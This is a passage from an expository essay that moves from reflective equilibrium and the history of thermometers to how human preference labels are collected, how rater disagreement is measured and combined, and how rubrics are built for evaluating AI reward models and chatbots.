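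Later writers brought in more of this outside material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a *narrow* equilibrium, in which a person finds principles that match her initial judgements and makes only small corrections, from a *wide* one, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories from fields such as psychology and economics. In the wide version, she may give up any of the judgements she started with.

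Adding theories doesn't help if they merely repeat the judgements. Suppose a woman believes that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle of justice that says so. She then claims further support from two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own free choice, and that nobody ever chooses freely. Together they imply the principle. But if she believes the second theory only because she wants that conclusion, she has counted one judgement twice. The philosopher Norman Daniels therefore required that background theories rest at least partly on judgements other than those that support the principle. This is the independence condition from the debate over Hume, applied within one person's beliefs.

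Michael DePaul replied that the requirement is unnecessary because anyone who invents theories to suit her judgements isn't following the method. His reply addresses deliberate cheating, but not a person who never notices that her theory of free choice grew out of her views on poverty.

### When rules and practice agree on a fallacy

A person can bring her rules and practice into full agreement and still reason badly. Stich and Nisbett (1980) gave three examples of this in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* to argue against Goodman.

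A roulette player commits the *gambler's fallacy* by believing that a number becomes more likely to win the longer it fails to come up. Many people bet by this rule, and some defend it when asked. Henry Coppée endorsed it in the 1874 revised edition of his logic textbook. When the book first appeared, he was professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, a post Goodman later held.

The second example is a quiz question: if both parents are at the 95th percentile for height, how tall will their children be on average? Most people answer about the 95th percentile, but the children will be shorter on average, because tall parents owe part of their height to causes they don't pass on. Francis Galton estimated in the nineteenth century that children differ from the average by about two-thirds as much as their parents do, which would put these children at around the 86th percentile.

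The third example concerns a medical treatment:

| | Cured | Not cured | Share cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 581 | 83 | 87.5% |
| No treatment | 287 | 41 | 87.5% |

Many people who see these counts conclude that the treatment works, citing the 581 cures. They will also agree with the general rule that if B often follows A, then A makes B more likely.

On Goodman's account, all three rules are justified for the people who hold them. Stich and Nisbett thought this absurd. They conceded that there is less evidence that people endorse such rules than that they reason by them, but Coppée's textbook shows that at least some people endorse them.

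A defender of Goodman can reply that these people haven't reflected enough. The gambler will often give up his rule when asked how a die could be affected by its earlier throws. Stich and Nisbett answered that argument can also lead people away from a correct belief. They told a few people that a fair coin must come up heads about half the time in the long run, so a run of heads has to be followed by extra tails. Some began to doubt their correct belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. Stich and Nisbett stopped there for moral reasons, so it remains a conjecture that they could have converted many of them.

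The argument about the coin is wrong. After ten heads in a row, a thousand further tosses should give about 500 heads, for a total of 510 out of 1,010, or 50.5 per cent. The extra heads are still there, but they have less effect on the percentage among so many tosses.

Stich and Nisbett next considered whether a rule is justified if *experts* on reasoning accept it on reflection. This standard excludes all three fallacies, but they rejected it too, because someone who says "the experts are wrong about this rule" may be foolish but isn't contradicting himself, as he would be if "justified" meant "accepted by experts". In their final account, calling a rule justified means saying that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker considers appropriate. They compared disputes over who those people are to political disputes, which people settle partly through power, personal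 style and historical accident.

That conclusion is unsatisfying because it would leave admirers of Milton and admirers of Ogilby each appealing to their own critics. But even if Stich and Nisbett are right about what people mean by "justified", we have reason to prefer the statistician to the gambler, whatever her standing, because her rule predicts roulette results better than his does.

### What coherence adds

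The philosopher Richard Brandt raised a more general objection in 1979. He argued that a person's confidence in her moral judgements is no reason to think they deserve confidence. If they don't, making them cohere won't make them any more credible.

A small calculation supports him. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and three judgements each have a chance $p$ of being right, independently of one another. If all three agree, the probability that they are right is

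$$\frac{p^3}{p^3 + (1-p)^3}.$$

With $p = 0.6$, agreement raises the probability to about 0.77. With $p = 0.5$ it stays at 0.5, and with $p = 0.4$ it falls to about 0.23. So when judgements are individually worse than chance, their agreement is evidence against them. If the second and third judgements copy the first, their agreement adds no evidence at any value of $p$.

Defenders reply that Brandt overlooks what people do on the way to equilibrium. They learn more about their judgements, compare rival principles and remove contradictions, and someone who has done this typically has more credible views than someone who hasn't. The reply is partly right, because at least one of two contradictory beliefs must be false, but a person can remove the contradiction by giving up the true one.

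Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued this point in 2010 with the extreme case of a man who judges that morality requires killing people at random. He is calm, confident and well informed, and he stands to gain nothing, so his judgement passes the usual tests for a considered judgement. He could also build a coherent set of principles around it. Kelly and McGrath concluded that the method should admit only judgements that a person is justified in holding.

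The usual reply is that excluding unjustified judgements at the outset would require a standard of justification, which the method was supposed to help us work out. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, argue against selecting judgements in advance at all. Carl Knight, a political philosopher, also doubts that we should admit only justified judgements, and he rejects Rawls's requirement that people feel confident in the judgements they use. He gives the example of someone with far-right convictions who feels a faint, uncertain pull towards equality. Requiring confidence would exclude the judgements that might have changed that person's mind.

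This is a good argument against filtering, but it doesn't make the random killer's principles any more credible. Knight compares him to a scientist who seems to follow scientific procedure but whose commitment to creationism spoils his findings. The comparison is only partly fair, because other people can date rocks and show that the creationist is wrong, while it's hard to say what comparable evidence the killer would face. T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's strongest supporters, accepts that a person may search conscientiously for equilibrium and still not be justified in accepting the principles she reaches.

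Reflection also seems to leave some errors uncorrected. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. As defenders reply, a person can take such findings into account as part of a wide reflective equilibrium, but the findings came from an experiment, not from further reflection on her principles.

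Baumberger and Brun's account of the method requires that enough of the resulting commitments have some credibility apart from their coherence with the rest. This answers Brandt's objection in principle but leaves open where the credibility comes from.

### How thermometers corrected the sense of heat

The history of temperature measurement shows how people can use a poor standard to build a better one. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The makers of the first thermometers had no trusted thermometer to check them against. To show that mercury expands evenly as it warms, for instance, a scientist has to plot its volume against its temperature, which she needs a thermometer to measure.

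People first judged temperature by their sense of hot and cold. The earliest instruments, *thermoscopes*, were tubes without a numerical scale, in which a level moved as the air or liquid inside warmed or cooled. People trusted them because they broadly agreed with the senses, and would have rejected one whose level was the same in snow as beside a fire.

Once people had thermoscopes, they could use them to correct their senses. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into a bowl of lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Even without an instrument, we can work out that at least one of these sensations must be misleading if the water has only one temperature. The thermoscope gives a steady reading in the bowl, which is a reason to rely on it where the hands conflict.

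Scientists also corrected the fixed points of their temperature scales. They had chosen boiling water because their thermometers seemed to return to the same mark each time. With better thermometers, they found that the mark varied with the air pressure and the kind of vessel. In the 1770s a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

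Thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings between the fixed points. Suppose we mark freezing as 0 and boiling as 100 on three tubes and divide the space between evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads about 44, and one filled with water about 26. We can't tell by touch which is right, because nobody can feel whether a bath is exactly halfway between freezing and boiling. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water and found that mercury came closest to 50. But he had to assume that the same amount of heat always warms water by the same number of degrees, and he couldn't check that without a trusted thermometer.

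In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less. If all thermometers of one type measure temperature correctly, they must agree with each other, since a bath can't have two temperatures at once. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass. They matched at freezing and boiling, but at high temperatures they differed by several degrees. Air thermometers containing air at different densities agreed closely.

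Changing the type of glass noticeably alters a mercury thermometer's reading because glass expands about a seventh as much as mercury. It hardly affects an air thermometer, since air expands about twenty times as much as mercury.

Like raters, thermometers can agree perfectly and still be wrong. A hundred tubes with the number 20 painted on them would all give the same reading, whatever the temperature. Regnault's result was convincing because he deliberately varied features that could have made the instruments disagree, and because the air thermometers still responded to heat. His test could show that a type of thermometer was unreliable, but not that a type that passed was correct. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule then used ordinary thermometers in experiments that let them calculate small corrections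 to the air thermometer.

Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. People adopt a standard that they can't fully justify, use it to develop a better one, and then correct the first with the second. He compares it to cleaning a pair of glasses. Someone with poor eyesight can't see the smudges on glasses in his hand, but he can see them if he puts the glasses on and looks in a mirror. This works only if he can already see well enough through the glasses to notice the smudges.

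Moral principles are harder to correct in this way. Skin, mercury, alcohol and air all respond to heat but have different faults, so scientists could use one to expose errors in another. Moral principles and moral judgements both come from people, often the same people. The factual claims behind a judgement, such as the Inquisition's claim about damnation, provide some independent check, but only on judgements that depend on such claims.

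### Correction and fitting

Someone who only fits a standard to a set of judgements stops once the standard reproduces them. To correct the judgements, she must be willing to overrule some of them using the standard, as scientists did with the boiling point.

That willingness isn't enough on its own. Suppose the gambler occasionally suspects that a roulette wheel's past spins don't affect the next one. If he uses his rule to dismiss the suspicion, his opinions will be more coherent but less accurate. Something other than his rule and his habits has to affect the result.

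He could record ten thousand spins and look only at those that came after his number had missed at least fifty times in a row. On a fair wheel with 37 numbers, there should be about 2,500 of these, and his number should win about 69 of them, or one in 37, the same as on any other spin. He would still have to trust his counting and assume that nobody had tampered with the wheel, but neither depends on the gambler's fallacy. The record won't help him, though, if he reads every loss as a sign that his number is now even more likely to win.

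## What preference labels record and how disagreement is combined

Preference labels exist only because somebody asked a person to choose, so a developer should ask what a single label records before combining several.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that developers who train models on preference labels assume that the rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the truth when raters disagree. Most research on disagreement is about how to combine labels. Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether raters had a preference in the first place, and they sort answers into four kinds.

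A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions twice, months apart, their two sets of answers were often barely related.

A *constructed preference* is one that the rater forms while answering, based on whatever catches her attention. Psychologists have found people who choose A over B but rate B higher when asked to score both, and people who decide differently when a 10 per cent death rate is described as a 90 per cent survival rate. These answers still carry some information. Someone who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on it.

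A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the task or in how a rater does it, such as when the rater misunderstands the scale or clicks without reading.

A *genuine preference* stays much the same over time and under rewording. It also fits the rater's related opinions and predicts what she does.

Developers should treat these four kinds of response differently. They should discard non-attitudes, but discarding a constructed preference may waste information that a better question would have captured. If a response is an artefact, they should fix the task or check the rater. However, all four kinds look the same in the data, where each is recorded as a choice such as "A beats B" or a score such as 72 out of 100.

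### The same rater, asked again

To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who had judged the same thing more than once, beginning with PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 683 pairs in which one person had rated very similar material twice. In 136 of these pairs (20 per cent), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

That figure probably overstates the inconsistency. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the replies were also identical in only 65 of those, and a rater can give different replies different scores without being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only the pairs in which the same model had written both replies, which left 44. In each of these, one person had scored the same exchange twice, and the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35.

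They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or as evasive. One rater gave 1 to a chatbot that only repeated the user's question, but had given it 47 on another occasion.

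The ratings are unstable, but the classification is much less certain. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of any reason to prefer one score to another, so it is unsurprising that all 18 unstable ratings of greetings and other generic exchanges were put in that category. They acknowledge that the coding is interpretive, and that studying only inconsistent ratings can't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

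### The same request, reworded

PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues picked seven pairs of similar prompts. In 673 cases, the same person had rated both prompts in a pair from 0 to 100. The researchers judged the prompts equally harmful in three of the pairs. In the other four, they judged one prompt worse, for instance because it asked for more graphic cruelty to a cat.

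On the equally harmful pairs, 16.7 per cent of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. On the unequal pairs, 7.9 per cent of raters scored the milder prompt as worse by more than 15 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the large gaps on equal pairs to wording. This is plausible for the reactor pair, because the average rating also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7. It's less convincing for a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, where 22 per cent of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart but the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. Raters may have disagreed about which version was worse, or their scores may have been unsteady whatever the wording. Without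 repeats of the same prompt, there is no way to tell. One version also included the phrase "without exploiting them", which by the researchers' own criteria should lower the rating.

In a small survey, 15 people rated two reworded pairs. The wording had a statistically significant effect on the ratings of one pair. Two of the 15 participants (about 13 per cent) changed their score by 15 points or more.

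### Harm verdicts without the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms reversed the majority harm verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100.

"Inconsistent" has a special meaning here. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater $a$ and theme $t$ with at least five ratings, they calculated

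$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within } t}{\text{average variance of equally many of } a\text{'s ratings, drawn at random}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means a rater's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters had ratios below 1, so their ratings depended on what they were rating.

Raters with a ratio below the median gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than those of raters above it. Since the two groups are about the same size, removing the less consistent half, those above the median, would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the groups.

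The reversed verdicts come from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels from the whole pool, panels of more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of less consistent raters reversed it on 11. The paper doesn't make clear how these counts relate to the 18.6 per cent. Some reversals must involve prompts on which raters were almost evenly split, where a small shift in opinion is enough to change the verdict.

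The bigger problem is that a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a rater is unreliable. In one of the seven pairs, the first question is about how a school records grades and the second is about which personal details it keeps on its pupils. Ghafouri and colleagues say that people *should* rate the second as more harmful. Yet a rater who does so adds to the variance within the privacy theme, while one who gives every privacy question 90 gets a low ratio. The stricter group may therefore contain people who draw fewer distinctions. The result shows that choosing raters by this measure changes the verdicts and would give a developer a stricter standard, but not that this standard is more accurate.

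Some researchers would rather account for inconsistency with a better statistical model, for example one that gives each rater a separate error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that no error rate can recover a preference the rater never had. That seems right, although a model that learned to give no weight to someone's ratings of greetings would have much the same effect as discarding them. Others attribute the inconsistency to inattention. The reply is that it persists among people who pass attention checks, but a person can pass those and still tire by the fortieth rating.

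Repeating some items is a cheap way to learn more about the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. They concede that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting raters by such tests produces better reward models.

### Why raters disagree

Asking one person twice can reveal that she is unsteady. It can't explain why two steady people disagree. The refund case from the start allows at least four explanations:

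| Source of disagreement | In the refund case | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater overlooks the 30-day deadline | She changes her choice when she rates the pair again, or when someone points out the deadline |
| Ambiguous task | The instruction doesn't mention whether to check the replies against the shop's policy | Raters agree more often after the developer rewrites the instruction |
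| Different readings of a word | To one rater "helpful" means kind, and to another it means useful | Each repeats her choice, but they explain "helpful" differently |
| Different values | Raters expect the same results from both replies, but care more about kindness or about money | They still disagree when they share the facts and a definition |

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, contains a clear case of a task that people could not perform in the same way. A non-expert and a professional annotation team independently labelled 90 items from abstracts of papers. They agreed on only 41 to 44 per cent of them. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, so the study also gives Cohen's kappa,

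$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would probably have agreed by luck. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.17, which implies that luck alone would have produced agreement on about 30 per cent of the items.

The study concludes that no judge, human or model, can be validated against a standard that doesn't exist. The plan is to use fewer labels, define them by conditions people can check, and measure human agreement before scoring any judge. That is sensible, but the two annotators also differed in expertise, which may explain some of their disagreement. If agreement rises after the labels are rewritten, the case that they were ambiguous will be stronger.

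A pilot can reveal such faults before the main study. Reiter (2024), in *human eval subjects must understand the task*, describes how he and Craig Thomson first had friends and colleagues try out a scheme for marking factual errors, and simplified it as a result. For genuine disagreement, he suggests recording the spread of opinions instead of a single assessment.

A pilot that measures only whether each rater is consistent will miss differences in how raters interpret a word. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three raters who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive and actionable, respectively. Each could pass every retest. To find the difference, researchers have to interview raters about what the criterion means to them. They can also use differential item functioning analysis, in which they compare groups who answer alike overall and look for single questions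 that the groups answer differently.

Different readings are hard to separate from different values, since people may read "helpful" as "kind" because they care about kindness. Suppose the shop defines a helpful reply as one that gets the customer her refund. All three raters might then choose B, though two of them might still think that a frustrated customer deserves warmth first. The shop is entitled to choose what it measures, but the raters' agreement wouldn't show that they share its values.

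### Majority vote

Majority vote works well when raters make independent errors. If each rater has a 70 per cent chance of picking the better reply, the majority of three raters will pick it 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of eleven will pick it 92 per cent of the time.

Majority voting works less well when people's preferences really differ. If 60 per cent of the population prefer A, a random panel of three will have a majority for A only 65 per cent of the time, and two such panels will agree only 54 per cent of the time. A larger panel would reproduce the population's majority more reliably, but the other 40 per cent would still disagree with it.

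A vote also ignores how much people care. Suppose that everyone's liking for a reply could be put on a common scale, known as *utility*:

| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% who slightly prefer A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% who strongly prefer B | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.70 |

The mean utility of A is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.36$, and that of B is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.70$. The majority picks A, although B's mean is almost twice as high.

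This doesn't prove that the majority is wrong, because the comparison depends on the common scale. If the first group's utilities were 6 and 5, the means would be 3.6 for A and 3.4 for B, and A would win. Everyone would make the same choices in both versions, so no number of "A or B?" questions could reveal which is true. Asking for ratings helps only if people use the rating scale in the same way.

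### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual reward model fits a score $\hat u$ to each reply instead of taking a vote. It uses the formula from the first section, $P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\hat u(A) - \hat u(B)\big)$, known as the Bradley-Terry model.

If the developer has only the comparison between A and B, and 60 per cent of labels favour A, the best fit is a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The formula suits a population whose members all slightly prefer A and sometimes choose B by mistake, but it gives the same gap for the two groups in the example, who never make mistakes.

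Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when the labels cover many replies. They use *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the training data, such as who she is, what mood she is in, or which instruction she received. They proved that with hidden context, the model ranks replies by their *Borda count*, which for a reply $a$ in a set $\mathcal{A}$ is

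$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, with ties counting as half. It is named after a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival they beat on each ballot.

The proof assumes unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any reply any score. The main idea is fairly simple. Apart from a small penalty that keeps the scores finite, the training loss is lowest when, for every reply $a$,

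$$\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big) = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b).$$

In words, the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ must equal the number $a$ actually gets. The left side increases with $\hat u(a)$, so the reply with more wins must have the higher score.

### A third reply changes the order

With only two replies, the Borda count agrees with the majority, but a third reply can change that. If the developer adds reply C, and the 60 per cent rank the three A, B, C while the 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, then B wins the Borda count even though the majority prefers A.

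| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

(The count includes one half for each reply's tie with itself.)

B now ranks first, although 60 per cent of people still prefer A to B and nobody prefers C to B. The fitted model gives A only about a 42 per cent chance of beating B.

This happens because the Borda count measures how strongly someone prefers B to A by how many other replies she places between them. The smaller group places B two places above A, while the larger group places A only one place above B, so B scores higher because $0.4 \times 2$ is more than $0.6 \times 1$. The result happens to match the mean utilities here. But if the larger group ranked the replies A, C, B and the smaller group ranked them B, A, C, then A would come first by a wide margin, even though nobody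 had changed their mind about A and B. So the winner can depend on which other replies the developer collected.

It also gives raters a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the table, the 60 per cent could put A back in first place by pretending to prefer C to B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the model still ranks replies by mean utility if hidden context affects every reply's utility like independent random noise with the same distribution. A rater's occasional slips may roughly fit this description, but differences between groups usually don't, because they affect some replies far more than others.

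Their example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for students from low-income families. A model trained on everyone's choices learns to leave the grant out. Most users then have a few lines less to read, but low-income students may miss their chance of going to college. They also warn that always deferring to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

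Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any method that learns only from comparisons fails in some cases to recover the order of mean utilities, even with unlimited labels.

### Pooling two different questions

Hidden context can also come from the developer. In a dataset published by Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful of two replies and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of labels and on both together. They then tested the models on *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

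| Training labels | Scored the harmful reply above the safe one | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model was trained on both sets without information about which question each rater had answered. It scored the harmful reply higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts.

The alternative they propose, *distributional preference learning*, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, reply $a$ has a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $s_a$, and the probability that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is

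$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reply that some raters love and others hate should get a large $s_a$.

The method also estimates the share of the variation in scores that the replies themselves account for. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two sets combined. The method therefore detected that information was missing, even though no one had marked which question each label answered, but it could not have identified that information. The researchers knew what it was because they had pooled the data themselves.

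To be cautious, they then scored each reply near the bottom of its range instead of at the mean. When they did this with another version of the method, the harmful reply won on 13.4 per cent of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1 per cent for the ordinary model trained on the same labels. Agreement on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

### How many raters an item needs

Evaluators need more than a few labels per item to measure the spread of opinion. With a fixed budget, that means fewer items. A thousand labels could cover 200 items with five raters each, or 50 items with 20 raters each.

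*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn et al., 2025), a study from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, tested such trade-offs with simulations based on real human ratings. These included toxicity ratings of 107,620 social media comments, safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, and offensiveness ratings of 4,554 items by raters in 21 countries.

For each simulated item, the researchers drew a set of probabilities, such as 70 per cent "toxic" and 30 per cent "not toxic". The human labels and model A's answers both came from these probabilities. Model B's answers came from the same probabilities mixed with 10 to 40 per cent random noise, so B was worse by construction. The researchers then checked whether an evaluator could detect the difference, using 100 to 50,000 labels in total and 1 to 500 raters per item.

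The answer depended on how the evaluator compared a model with people. *Accuracy* counts how often the model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. *Total variation* compares the full distributions:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m}\big|P_{\text{model}}(m \mid i) - P_{\text{human}}(m \mid i)\big|,$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $m$ runs over the possible answers. Suppose a model always answers "toxic". On a comment that 95 per cent of people call toxic, its total variation is 0.1, and on one that 60 per cent call toxic, it is 0.8. Accuracy treats both answers as equally correct.

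For every dataset, Pandita and colleagues found at least one measure that could tell the models apart with 1,000 labels or fewer. The smallest sufficient set of labels almost always had more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026) describe the study in *Building better AI benchmarks* and say that the usual one, three or five raters are often too few. They add that extra items help more when the measure is accuracy, whereas total variation requires extra raters.

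Other results only partly agree. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating for each of $n$ documents ranked systems more consistently than two ratings for each of $n/2$. That study didn't test larger panels, and it examined the stability of rankings, not the spread of opinion. The results in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) were less encouraging about the total number of labels needed. In its simulations, even with 1,000 items, evaluators needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 labels, to separate two models by mean absolute error.

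Real raters also label many items and bring the same habits to each one. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for the toxicity comments. "More than ten" is therefore best treated as a warning that panels of three are too small. An evaluator who wants an exact number would need to run a simulation with her own data.

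In the 2025 simulation, model A counts as the best possible model because it answers exactly as people do. The study therefore shows how many labels an evaluator needs to detect a departure from human answers, whether or not those answers are good.

### Keeping every label

Developers who have already paid for several labels per item lose little by storing them all. Unlike a file of majority verdicts, the full set lets them find the items that raters disagreed on and read those first, change how they combine labels later, and check whether one group of raters is regularly outvoted. If they also store who gave each label and under which instructions, they preserve some of the context behind the labels.

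But a distribution of labels doesn't reveal where the disagreement came from. Sixty per cent of labels could favour A in any of these populations:

- 60 per cent of people firmly prefer A and 40 per cent firmly prefer B;
- everyone is torn, and picks A six times out of ten;
- 20 per cent firmly prefer A, and the rest have no opinion and choose at random.

Asking the same people again would help distinguish these populations. Everybody in the first would repeat their choice, but only 52 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in the third would, assuming that they don't remember their earlier answer. Disagreement between people with stable preferences may be worth preserving in a chatbot's answers, but there is no good reason to train it to reproduce random choices.

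Even firm and well-understood preferences may not reflect quality. If most raters misread the 30-day limit, as in the first section, a judge that predicts their split exactly will reproduce the mistake, and larger panels would only measure the mistake more precisely. The same is true of a taste for long answers, or any other habit most raters share.

Keeping the dissenting label in the refund case at least gives the developer a reason to look again. One of the three raters chose B, and if the developer asks her why, she'll mention the four days. He can then check the shop's policy, which doesn't depend on how many raters noticed it.

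## How rubrics are derived from answers already judged good

The developer in the refund case took his rubric from the reply that most raters preferred. Other developers start from expert knowledge, from a model answer, or from what graders notice as they work. The starting point affects whether the rubric can contradict the labels that developers later compare it with.

### Criteria that experts write in advance

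HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing chatbots, uses rubrics written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can lose points for dangerous advice. The rubrics contain 14.7 criteria on average, according to *Rubricon* (2026), which compares ways of generating rubrics automatically.

A physician who writes the criterion "tells the user to go to an emergency department" draws on medical knowledge, not on an answer that somebody approved. Her criterion can therefore count against an answer that most raters like. But someone still has to decide whether an answer meets the criterion, and physicians often disagree about that.

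Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion, nearly all of which had only two graders. Because 77 per cent of all verdicts were "met", two physicians who gave that verdict at random at the same rate would agree on about 65 per cent of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36.

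HealthBench reported that physicians agreed with one another 55 to 75 per cent of the time, and that the model GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro F1, a measure that gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as "met" verdicts. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme.

Replacing a few criteria or physicians would probably not have reduced disagreement much. Differences between criteria explained at most 6.9 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing information made more difference. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2 per cent when nothing was uncertain and 13.4 per cent when the medicine itself was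 uncertain. So evaluators could reduce some disagreement by including more information about the patient.

Even this explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation may be the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found in raters of chatbots. The analysis also covers only HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, and hastily written criteria might matter much more.

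### Criteria extracted from approved answers

A cheaper method is to give a language model one approved answer and ask it what any good answer should contain. Suppose the shop's support manager writes a reference reply to the customer with the crackling headphones, and a model turns each of her statements into a criterion. If she mentions the four days, the rubric will include the deadline, even if no rater would have noticed it. Any mistake she makes about the deadline will also end up in the rubric, which will then penalise every reply that gives the correct deadline.

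A developer can also use many approved texts. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026), a model proposes criteria for judging whether a text suits a particular user. The method keeps a criterion $r$ only if enough of the texts in the user's history satisfy it:

$$\frac{\text{number of the user's past texts that satisfy } r}{\text{number of the user's past texts}} \ge \tau,$$

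where $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. With a threshold of 0.8 and 20 past emails, "opens with a greeting" would need to hold for at least 16 of them.

This makes sense for style, because a person's habits are good evidence of how her emails usually sound, but it would be a bad way to find criteria for accuracy. If she misspelt a client's name in 18 of the 20 emails, the misspelling would pass the test too.

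### Criteria inferred from preferred and rejected answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, automated a version of the refund developer's method on a large scale:

1. They give a language model a prompt and two or more answers in order of preference. The model writes "hard rules", which cover the user's explicit requirements, and "principles", which cover general qualities such as sound reasoning.
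2. They give the same model the finished rubric and ask it to compare the answers again.
3. They discard the rubric if the model's verdict differs from the preference label. If there are more than two answers, the model has to get at least half of the pairs right, and only those pairs stay in the dataset.
4. They use what remains to train one model to write rubrics for new prompts and another to judge answers with them.

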